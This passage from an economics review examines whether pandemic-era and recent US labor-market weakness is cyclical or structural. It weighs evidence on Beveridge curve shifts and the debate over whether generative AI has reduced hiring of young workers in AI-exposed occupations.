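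Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller of the Federal Reserve replied in *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of a Soft Landing?* (2022). In past downturns, layoffs surged as vacancies fell. If layoffs stayed low this time, the economy could move down the steep part of the curve. They estimated that lowering the vacancy rate from about 7 to 4.6 percent would raise unemployment by only about 1 percentage point, close to the 1.1 points in the simple example above.

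Figura and Waller were right. By late 2024 the vacancy rate was about 4.5 percent, and unemployment had risen only from 3.6 percent to a little over 4 percent. The rise was even smaller than they had estimated because the Beveridge curve also moved back inward, which means the fall in matching efficiency that Blanchard and colleagues treated as lasting was mostly temporary. The historical pattern Blanchard and colleagues relied on was real, but it came from a handful of recessions, none of which had started with so many vacancies.

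### How extreme observations distort models

The pandemic also made later data harder to judge, because most statistical models give extreme observations a large influence. The unemployment rate rose by 10.4 percentage points in April 2020, whereas a typical monthly surprise is about 0.2 points. Because least squares adds up squared errors, that one month counts as much as about 2,700 ordinary months.

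The distortion affects persistence, which matters most for telling temporary shocks from lasting ones. In the earlier model of the cycle, a fraction $\rho$ of each month's deviation carries over to the next. Suppose the estimate from 400 ordinary months is $\rho = 0.98$, so that half of a rise in unemployment remains after almost three years. Adding only April to December 2020, when unemployment fell unusually fast from its peak, lowers the estimate to about 0.91, and half of a rise would disappear in less than eight months. An economist using that estimate would expect any later slump to end quickly, and could mistake an ordinary slow recovery for a structural break.

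Extreme months can also hide a real break. Adding April 2020 to the 400 ordinary months raises the estimated noise from 0.2 to almost 0.6 points, so a shift would have to be nearly three times as large for a test to find it.

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed a correction in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020* (2022). A VAR, or vector autoregression, is a model that forecasts several series from their own and each other's past values. For a single series, their idea amounts to

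$$y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1} + s_t\,e_t$$

where $s_t$ is the size of shocks relative to normal. It equals one before March 2020, takes a separate value in each of March, April and May, and then gradually returns toward one. The data determine these values and the speed of the return. Each month then gets a weight of $1/s_t^2$. If shocks were ten times as large as normal throughout April to December 2020, each of those months would count only a hundredth as much as an ordinary one, and the estimate of $\rho$ in the example would return to about 0.98.

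A simpler option is to drop the pandemic months. Lenza and Primiceri find that this can be good enough for estimating coefficients but not for forecasting, because it greatly understates uncertainty. A forecaster who dropped those months in mid-2020 would have assumed that shocks were already back to their normal size.

Their correction assumes that the pandemic changed the size of shocks but not the relationships between series. The shifts in the Beveridge curve show that this was not entirely true. A method that gives little weight to the pandemic months also gives little weight to early evidence of lasting changes that began then, such as the rise of remote work.

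### Which early signs were informative

Vacancy data were more useful for ruling out structural change than for confirming it. When vacancies fall as unemployment rises, as in Abraham and Katz's data, reallocation is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. Kocherlakota in 2010 and Blanchard and colleagues in 2022 inferred a lasting problem from an outward shift of the Beveridge curve (more vacancies at a given unemployment rate), but both shifts mostly faded.

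The high share of temporary layoffs in 2020 was a useful sign that the shock would fade. In April, more than three-quarters of unemployed people said they expected to be recalled, and employment did recover quickly. A low share is much less informative. It was low in both 2001 and 2008, but the factory jobs lost after 2001 did not return, while the rise in unemployment after 2008 eventually reversed fully.

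The speed of a change was a poor guide to whether it would last. Lazear and Spletzer argued that the rise in unemployment after 2007 was not structural because most structural changes take longer. They were right about that episode, but remote work became common within weeks in 2020 and lasted.

Firms' plans were more informative about things the firms could decide themselves. Employers could decide how much remote work to allow, and their plans in May 2020 were at least right about the direction of change. Shopify's expansion, by contrast, depended on what millions of shoppers would do once stores reopened.

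The clearest evidence of which changes would last came after pandemic restrictions ended and stores and offices could operate normally. Online retail's share then fell back toward its old trend, while remote work stayed far above its 2019 level. Telling the two apart was possible only because the restrictions ended, and it took until about two years after vaccines became available.

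## Do AI-exposed jobs show a break that other jobs do not?

Young workers in AI-exposed jobs have fared worse since late 2022 than young workers in other jobs, and the gap is still growing. For workers of all ages together, exposed and unexposed jobs have fared about the same. It is unclear whether AI caused the gap among young workers, because exposed jobs were already faring worse before ChatGPT's release, and gaps of about the same size opened after the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

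### Comparing jobs by AI exposure

Most studies use difference-in-differences, as Pierce and Schott did for Chinese imports, with AI exposure in place of the tariff threat. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a widely used exposure score, which measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A task gets full weight if GPT-4 could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require additional software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks would score 0.5 if GPT-4 could speed up four of them this much by itself and two more with additional software.

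*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applies this score to ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three, a difference-in-differences of −21 points. Employment in the exposed group is at 89 percent of its 2022 level, which is 19 percent lower than the 110 percent it would have reached if it had kept pace.

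Write $\hat\beta$ for this difference. It measures AI's effect only if exposed and other jobs would have moved in parallel without AI. If some other shock hit at the same time, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \text{AI effect} + (s_E - s_U)\times\text{shock}$$

where $s_E$ and $s_U$ are the sensitivities of exposed and unexposed jobs to that shock. Suppose interest rates rise by 5 points, and each point costs exposed jobs 2 percent of employment but other jobs only 1 percent. The design would then show a gap of about 5 percent even if AI had done nothing.

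One remedy is to make the same comparison for older workers and subtract it, which removes the effect of any shock that hits exposed jobs equally at every age. Economists call the result a triple difference. Meng and Chen calculate one from government employment records for industries in 21 states, comparing the four quarters through September 2022 with the last quarter of 2025. The table shows changes in the logarithm of employment times 100, which are close to percentage changes. The figure for older workers in other industries can be calculated from the other figures.

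| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
| Ages 35–44 | +2.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| Triple difference | | | −17.8 |

A triple difference still includes any shock that hits young workers in exposed jobs hardest, and a general hiring freeze could be such a shock. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people usually enter them at 22 or later, and employment in these jobs at ages 22–25 depends heavily on recent hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the sample for that age group is small.

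### What else changed in 2022

ChatGPT came out eight months after the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate increases in four decades. Technology firms were also cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) points out that several such changes affected the white-collar occupations that score highest on AI exposure.

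| When | What changed | Why exposed jobs might suffer more |
|---|---|---|
| From 2020 | Remote work spreads | Beginners learn less at a distance, and many exposed jobs can be done from home |
| From 2020 | The pandemic disrupts schools and colleges | Exposed jobs employ more graduates |
| Early 2022 | Software job postings peak, then fall sharply | Software jobs are among the most exposed |
| Tax year 2022 | Firms must deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years | Developers become more expensive after tax |
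| March 2022 | Interest rates begin to rise | Some industries' hiring depends more on borrowing costs |
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, becomes publicly available | Programmers can use it, but few others can |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | It can help with many kinds of office work |

Changes specific to software explain little of the gap in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate is essentially unchanged when they leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

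Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young workers' employment fell 18 points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for how often job ads offered remote work lowers the gap to 15 points. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much more of the relationship.

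Controlling for education makes the largest difference. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 and is only marginally significant. Economists could disagree about whether to make this adjustment. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of the real effect. If young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller estimate is better. These data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, which leaves hardly any unexposed graduate jobs to compare with.

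### Evidence for an effect on young workers

The payroll gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers have left those jobs no more often than other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Reading 13, 16 and 19 percent as a series would therefore make the gap seem to have grown faster than it has.

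Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, finds a similar decline in Census Bureau data that match workers to their employers. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industry-state groups, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Employment again fell mainly because hiring fell. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is calculated as a share of employment, which had shrunk.

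Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with ChatGPT being the cause, but the drop is suspiciously fast. Firms would have had to cut hiring before they had any experience of using ChatGPT at work. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, calls the early timing somewhat surprising because AI models could do so little in 2022.

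Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised jobs for people to build generative AI into its operations, and compared junior employment at adopters and other firms. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups until 2022, then fell at the adopters from early 2023, mostly because they hired less. This method comes closer to measuring AI use than an exposure score does. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that already plans to operate with fewer junior workers may adopt it for that reason.

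*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. Among those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

National surveys give much smaller estimates than the payroll data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a confidence interval of −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but they differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey to account for immigration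 may explain part of the difference. But ADP's sample also contains few small firms, and some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside it.

Meng and Chen had a similar problem with another household survey, the Current Population Survey. Their triple difference for the whole country was −12.7, but it shrank to −2.0 and became statistically insignificant when they gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month. The national figure reflects large occupations, while the equal-weighted one gives a small occupation in Wyoming as much influence as a large one in California. Both are valid, but an effect that appears in only one is probably not spread evenly across exposed jobs.

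### Evidence against an effect

Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of being on unemployment benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups. This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones such as construction. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, then narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters.

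The risk in exposed occupations had been rising for months before ChatGPT came out, and it leveled off afterward. Frank and colleagues also estimated the break dates from the data instead of assuming one in November 2022. In most occupations and states, they found no distinct break at the release. The exceptions include computer occupations in California and Washington, where the risk rose afterward and AI may have contributed.

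These results conflict less with the payroll data than they seem to. Benefits usually go to people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in the records. If AI reduces hiring but not the number of existing jobs, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results suggest, unemployment claims are a poor measure of its effect.

Frank and colleagues also studied graduates, using more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 already had an unusually small share of new starts in the most exposed tenth of jobs. They were also underrepresented in the best-paid jobs, which suggests a generally weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

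In the same profiles, graduates whose first job was highly exposed used to find work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they appeared to take longer. The reversal disappeared when Frank and colleagues followed every class for the same number of months. The data ended in December 2024, too early to include many of the people in the latest classes who took longest to find work.

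Unemployment figures for workers as a whole show no AI effect either. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment in its latest analysis, from October 14. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that AI has not caused widespread job losses, so the dispute is mainly about young workers.

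In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect of AI on unemployment in the class of 2026, which they consider the first to graduate after AI use at work became widespread. Because young graduates' unemployment rate is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates, either on their own or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by almost 2 points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

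This does not contradict the Census Bureau's result for exposed majors, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison pools all majors and counts someone who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop as employed. Their comparison years also include 2024 and 2025, so if AI had already raised graduates' unemployment by then, the baseline would include part of the effect.

### Are exposed jobs more sensitive to interest rates?

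A 5-point rise in interest rates could explain the 19 percent gap only if each point reduced young workers' employment in exposed jobs by almost 4 percent more than in other jobs. The two sides disagree mainly about whether exposed jobs are that sensitive to rates.

When Frank and colleagues let the difference in unemployment risk between AI-exposed and other jobs vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, they find no significant additional effect from ChatGPT's release. Without the interest-rate term, the same regression shows a large and highly significant effect after the release.

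The result is a strong reason to be wary of before-and-after comparisons, but weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. The policy rate was low for most of the years before 2022 and has been much higher since, so it closely tracks a variable that switches on in late 2022. When two variables overlap this much, a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Frank and colleagues don't claim that any one of the competing forces was decisive.

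Estimates of how jobs responded to interest rates in the past avoid this overlap. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs, not more. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap in the payroll data almost unchanged.

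That control has weaknesses. Its sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how interest rates affect goods-producing industries. They also don't distinguish between age groups. A technology firm that relied on cheap funding in 2021 and stopped hiring graduates in 2022 might not be counted as sensitive to interest rates.

Tucker estimates sensitivity to monetary policy by industry and also finds that AI-exposed industries are not especially sensitive. He calculates that unexpected changes in monetary policy through 2023 may explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline, which would be about 3 percentage points of a 12 percent fall. Interest rates could have contributed more, because his method counts only unexpected policy changes, and firms also respond to increases they expected.

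The payroll gap has kept growing since interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. Higher rates can reduce hiring with a delay, but their effect should weaken each year. It is therefore hard to blame the 2022 and 2023 increases alone for a gap that is still widening in mid-2026.

### Expectations and gradual progress

Exposed jobs may have weakened before ChatGPT's release because firms expected AI to do more of the work and cut hiring in advance. This could help explain the immediate drop in hiring that Tucker found, but it doesn't fit early 2022 well, when few employers outside the technology industry had reason to expect a tool like ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot became publicly available only in June 2022, and it cannot explain why unemployment risk also rose among office administrators and architects.

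Frank and colleagues cite a randomized experiment that tested the role of expectations. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do came to believe it could automate more white-collar work, but they did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity and new roles instead. The experiment measured plans rather than actual hiring, so it makes the expectations explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

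Another objection is that AI has no single start date. Frank and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three months since 2024. ChatGPT's release suddenly made many more people aware of AI but did not change how fast the technology was improving.

A before-and-after comparison is misleading when an effect builds up gradually. If AI's effect on employment grew steadily from zero in November 2022 to 20 percent in mid-2026, the average over the whole period would be only about 10 percent. The comparison would also count any earlier decline that continued as an effect of AI. Critics who point to the lack of a break in November 2022 have therefore shown that ChatGPT's release did not suddenly change the job market, but they have not ruled out a gradual effect.

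When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed and other jobs within the same firm in the same month, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. This comparison removes the effects of shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a loss of funding. They conclude that other factors probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024. SIEPR finds an AI effect more plausible from 2024 because more firms were using AI by then and the models were better. The August revision weakens the within-firm result somewhat, because those estimates varied with the choice of sample and were more sensitive than the others to changes in data processing.

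If better AI models were the main cause, one might also expect the gap to widen faster as progress speeds up. So far it has not. The gap widened by 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025, about 0.5 points a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, slightly less than 0.4 points a month. But firms may be slow to start using new models, in which case the effect of recent progress is still to come.

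Exposure also changes over time. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million job postings. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. They attribute 52 percent of the decline in exposure from late 2023 on to firms advertising different jobs, and 39 percent to firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. A fixed score for each occupation misses such changes and so can misclassify jobs, which usually makes a real effect look smaller.

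Wang and colleagues also find that postings for senior jobs changed earlier than those for junior jobs. This fits poorly with the idea that AI affects beginners first, though firms can change what they advertise without employing fewer people.

### What a convincing study would show

The payroll data have a large pre-trend, which makes them less convincing evidence of a break. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. It has since fallen another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a correction of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped once relative employment returned to its earlier level.

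This is a good argument, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The first 13 points took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, and the next 17 took 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. The case that AI is responsible therefore depends on assuming that the decline would otherwise have ended in late 2022, almost exactly when ChatGPT came out. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's comparison of firms does better on this check, but Frank and colleagues point out that even there, junior employment overall had begun to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022.

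The effect should also be larger where people use AI more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10 percent lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, while working with AI had no clear association with their employment. Interest rates don't obviously explain this pattern.

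They also found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell the most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most. This evidence is weaker because states where many people use AI may also have many technology firms, which were cutting back anyway.

Studies that observe AI adoption directly, by contrast, do not link it to job losses. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no decline in early-career employment specific to workplaces that had adopted AI. SIEPR reports that employment at US firms that bought AI tools grew 10 percent in the two years after adoption. But growing firms may be more likely to buy new software, so that figure could make AI look better for jobs than it is.

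Another check is to repeat the analysis with false release dates. If the method finds an equally large effect for an event that never happened, the original result means little. The payroll data would fail this test with a false date of mid-2020, showing a 13-point drop by November 2022, but that date is an unfair choice because it starts the comparison at the peak of the pandemic boom.

Meng and Chen ran a fairer version of the test, using many periods without a recession. The recent triple difference was more negative than the normal range for those periods, so the decline is unusual outside a downturn. They also randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, and about 12 percent of the shuffles gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. Much of the decline may therefore have occurred across whole sectors, such as information or finance, rather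 than in the most exposed industries within them.

Finally, a convincing study would compare the present with recessions before generative AI. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the periods during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The triple differences were −16.8 and −19.3, compared with −17.8 now, so beginners in AI-exposed industries evidently fell behind in earlier downturns too.

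Effects of similar size can have different causes. Each estimate has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points, so the true effects could differ considerably. The earlier declines also affected both age groups in exposed industries, while older workers' employment there now appears stable or slightly higher. The US has not had a recession since 2020, so something else has produced a gap of the size that recessions used to cause. AI could be responsible, but so could a long slump in hiring that never led to mass layoffs.

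## How much of the current weakness in hiring is cyclical?

Probably more than half of the current weakness in hiring is cyclical. Between mid-2023 and early 2026, unemployed people found it harder to get work whether or not AI could do their jobs, and highly exposed workers accounted for at most about a third of the decline in job-finding. Unemployment has also fallen since late 2025, which fits a temporary slump better than a growing loss of jobs to AI. But a decline that affects everyone can also have lasting causes, so these estimates do not measure the cyclical part directly.

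### The job market in late 2026

US employers are hiring slowly and laying off few people. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that hires in October equaled 3.4 percent of employment. Layoffs were 1 percent, near historic lows, and quits were 2.1 percent. Hires therefore barely exceeded quits and layoffs combined, at 3.1 percent. Much hiring replaces people who leave, so it can fall because fewer workers quit, even if firms want as many employees as before.

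The autumn data are mixed. In September, Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence that the year's recovery was regaining momentum after a pause. In October, the job openings rate rose to 4.6 percent, its highest since May 2024. But payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which leaves average growth of 47,000 a month over the three months.

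Payrolls alone can't show whether firms want fewer workers or can't find more. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, believes the economy is at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, though the population update mentioned earlier may account for some of that. But if a shortage of workers were the main problem, firms should be bidding up pay, and hourly wages grew only 3 percent over the year, less than inflation of 3.7 percent. Both the supply of labor and the demand for it are probably weak.

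Job openings give the clearest sign of a cycle. The openings rate fell from 7.5 percent in March 2022 to 4.0 percent in December 2025, while unemployment rose. Since then, openings have recovered and unemployment has fallen. Both moved along the Beveridge curve, as they would if demand had fallen and then recovered.

The Beveridge curve, which relates job openings to unemployment, may also have shifted outward a little. In early 2020, the openings rate was about 4.5 percent and unemployment was 3.5 percent. In October 2026, the openings rate was similar, at 4.6 percent, but unemployment was 4.1 percent. The outward shifts after 2008 and 2020 mostly faded, though, so the extra half a point or so of unemployment is weak evidence of a lasting change.

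### Flows in and out of unemployment

The unemployment rate is easier to interpret when split into the flows behind it. Write $s$ for the monthly job-loss rate, as in the Beveridge curve model, and $f$ for the job-finding rate. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal, $s(1-u) = f u$, so

$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{s}{f}$$

Suppose the separation rate $s$ is 1.1 percent and the job-finding rate $f$ is 30 percent, which gives unemployment of 3.5 percent. If $f$ falls to 23 percent, unemployment rises to 4.6 percent with no increase in layoffs. If $f$ had stayed at 30 percent, $s$ would have had to rise to about 1.4 percent to raise unemployment by the same amount.

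Unemployment rose recently without extra layoffs. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, attribute the rise almost entirely to people leaving unemployment more slowly. Most recessions, by contrast, begin with a surge in layoffs.

Comparing job-finding rates across groups of workers can help separate cyclical from structural change. If demand weakens everywhere, job finding should fall for everyone, but if firms permanently need fewer people for certain work, it should fall mainly for the people who do that work. The comparison has to allow for how each group behaved in past cycles, because some groups suffer more than others in downturns, an objection Abraham and Katz raised against Lilien.

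### The Richmond Fed decomposition

*Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) applies this logic to the period from July 2023 to March 2026. It sorts people into three types by how closely they are attached to work. Primary workers, about 55 percent of the population, almost always have a job. Secondary workers, about 14 percent, are also strongly attached but are unemployed more often. Tertiary workers, the remaining 31 percent, are often outside the labor force. The paper then splits primary and secondary workers by whether their occupation's AI exposure is above or below the median, which gives five groups.

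The outflow rate, the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment in a month, is an average of the five groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the unemployed. A change in it therefore has two parts:

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_g \text{share}_g \times \Delta f_g + \sum_g f_g \times \Delta\text{share}_g$$

The second sum, which captures changes in who is unemployed, accounts for less than 3 percent of the decline. Almost all of the decline comes from lower outflow rates within the groups.

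Less-exposed primary and secondary workers account for about half of the decline, and less-exposed secondary workers contribute the most of any group. Primary workers in highly exposed occupations had the steepest fall, but they make up too few of the unemployed to account for most of the decline. Borovičková and Macaluso estimate that this group contributed no more than about a third.

Even a third probably overstates how much these workers differed from everyone else. Suppose they are 20 percent of the unemployed and their outflow rate falls 12 points, while everyone else's falls 6. They contribute 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points to a total decline of 7.2, which is a third. But their rate fell only 6 points more than everyone else's, and that difference contributes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, or a sixth of the total.

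The outflow rate from unemployment also counts people who stop looking for work, so it is not quite a job-finding rate. It can rise because more discouraged workers give up, even if firms are not hiring more.

### From divergence to AI

Before 2023, the outflow rates of primary and secondary workers usually rose and fell together. They have since diverged, and the gap is concentrated among primary workers in exposed occupations. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is the main cause of the structural part of the weakness in hiring.

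That step is weaker than the decomposition. They attribute a similar, brief gap in the early 2000s to the spread of personal computers. But computers had been spreading through offices for two decades by then, while the technology bust and the 2001 recession had just hit many of the same jobs. If the bust caused the earlier gap, a slump in particular industries can produce this pattern temporarily. The technology industry has also slumped since 2022, as firms cut back after the pandemic.

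The exposure score is also a problem because it comes from a 2020 paper by Michael Webb and can't reflect what language models could later do. A newer score would move some occupations across the median, which could widen or narrow the gap.

A decline common to all groups could still be lasting. AI could slow hiring in less-exposed jobs if displaced office workers start competing for them. Workers may also have become less willing to change jobs over the long term, which would leave fewer positions to fill. Part of the decline measured from July 2023 is a return to normal, because the job market was unusually tight then.

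### Ahn and Carollo's trend estimates

Ahn and Carollo divide workers in two ways. Exposure is the same task-based score as in the payroll study of young workers. Adoption measures how often job ads in the worker's industry ask for AI skills. The two scores define four groups:

| AI exposure | AI adoption | Share of labor force | Rise in unemployment, end of 2022 to May 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
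| Low | Low | 43% | 0.4 |
| Low | High | 6% | slightly negative |
| High | Low | 27% | about 0.5 |
| High | High | 24% | just under 1 |

Unemployment normally swings more over the business cycle in jobs with low exposure to AI, so an ordinary slump should have raised it most in those jobs. Instead, it rose most in highly exposed jobs, which is the best evidence that the weakness is not purely cyclical. The rise came mainly from unemployed people taking longer to find work. Since 2023, openings per unemployed person in highly exposed jobs have also stayed below their pre-pandemic level, while those in low-exposure jobs have roughly returned to theirs.

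To estimate how much of this will last, Ahn and Carollo proceed in four steps:

1. Take each group's monthly job-loss and job-finding rates from 2013 to May 2026, leaving out March 2020 to December 2021.
2. Split each rate into trend, cycle and noise.
3. Put the two trends into the formula for steady unemployment, which gives a natural rate for the group.
4. Average the groups by their shares of the labor force.

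The national natural rate is about 0.2 points higher than in December 2022. Ahn and Carollo measure each group's contribution by holding its natural rate at the December 2022 level and calculating how much less the national rate rises. Highly exposed workers in high-adoption industries add 0.12 points, which implies that the natural rate within that group rose by about half a point. Highly exposed workers in low-adoption industries add 0.05 points, and so do workers with low exposure in low-adoption industries, for whom immigration is a likelier cause than AI.

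The uncertainty is considerable, and Ahn and Carollo describe their result as a risk that the natural rate has risen rather than a firm finding. Some of the risk of error comes from fixing the length of the cycle at three years. In their model, about 98 percent of any one cyclical disturbance fades within that time, so a longer slump will tend to be counted as a change in trend. After 2008, unemployment took about seven years to recover. The sample also contains no ordinary recession from which to estimate how each group's job finding responds to one.

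The low- and high-adoption groups change over time because the cutoff between them is fixed at the 2025 average, while an industry's score rises as more of its job ads mention AI. Some industries must have crossed the cutoff in 2024 and 2025, so part of the change in the high-adoption group may come from changes in its membership.

### A second estimate from unequal job prospects

Ahn and Carollo also estimate structural unemployment without separating trend from cycle. If openings are in one kind of work and job seekers in another, some people will have much better chances of finding a job than others. They predict each unemployed person's chance from AI exposure, AI adoption, age, education and market conditions, and measure the spread of these predictions by their standard deviation. The change in structural unemployment is then approximately

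$$\Delta SU \approx \frac{U}{\alpha f \sqrt{2\pi}} \times \Delta(\text{standard deviation})$$

where $U$ is 4 percent, $f$ is 0.3, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. The AI scores have widened the spread by 0.8 points, or 0.008, since late 2022. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, structural unemployment rises by 0.14 points, and with $\alpha$ = 0.5 by 0.09.

The two estimates are similar in size, but this is weaker support for the 0.2-point estimate than it seems, because both methods use the same household survey and the same AI scores. The prediction equation was fitted only to data from 2023 on and uses the same coefficients in every month, so the spread due to AI can widen only if the scores become more unequal. The scores did become more unequal as some industries began to mention AI in many more ads, but the method does not check whether actual job finding became more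 unequal at the same pace. The equation also explains only about half a percent of the variation in who finds work.

### How the estimates compare

| Source | Period | Measure | Result for AI-exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borovičková and Macaluso | July 2023 to March 2026 | Fall in the outflow rate | At most about a third of it |
| Ahn and Carollo, trends | December 2022 to May 2026 | Natural rate | +0.17 points |
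| Ahn and Carollo, job prospects | Late 2022 to May 2026 | Structural unemployment | +0.09 to +0.14 points |

The national unemployment rate rose 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026. An increase of 0.17 points is about a quarter of that rise, and the estimate from job prospects is between an eighth and a fifth of it. In all three results, exposed workers account for less than half of the problem.

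The sources disagree more about whether unemployment rose faster in jobs exposed to AI. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that it has risen faster in those jobs since late 2022, especially among young workers, because people in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs more often. SIEPR, as described above, finds almost equal increases in the most and least exposed fifths.

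This conflict can arise partly from how narrowly each study defines exposure. In Ahn and Carollo's data, unemployment rose 1.4 percentage points in occupations where AI could help with at least three-quarters of the tasks, but those occupations employ only 4 percent of the labor force. A study that looks at the most exposed fifth includes many people whose jobs changed less.

The other choice is how to treat unemployed people who have no previous occupation. When Ahn and Carollo include them, the rise in the least exposed group grows from 0.4 to 0.9 points. They assign these people the average exposure scores of similar people with very little work history. A computer science graduate who never got a first programming job could therefore count as a low-exposure worker, and AI's effect would appear in the wrong group.

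### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, give a much larger number. They estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at the pace of 2005–19 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

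The data show the fall of 700,000 jobs directly, but the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on extending the old trend in a straight line for seven years. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs now, against 33.4 million on that trend. If normal growth had slowed by 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019, there would be no shortfall. An aging population could account for some slowing, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as other possible causes.

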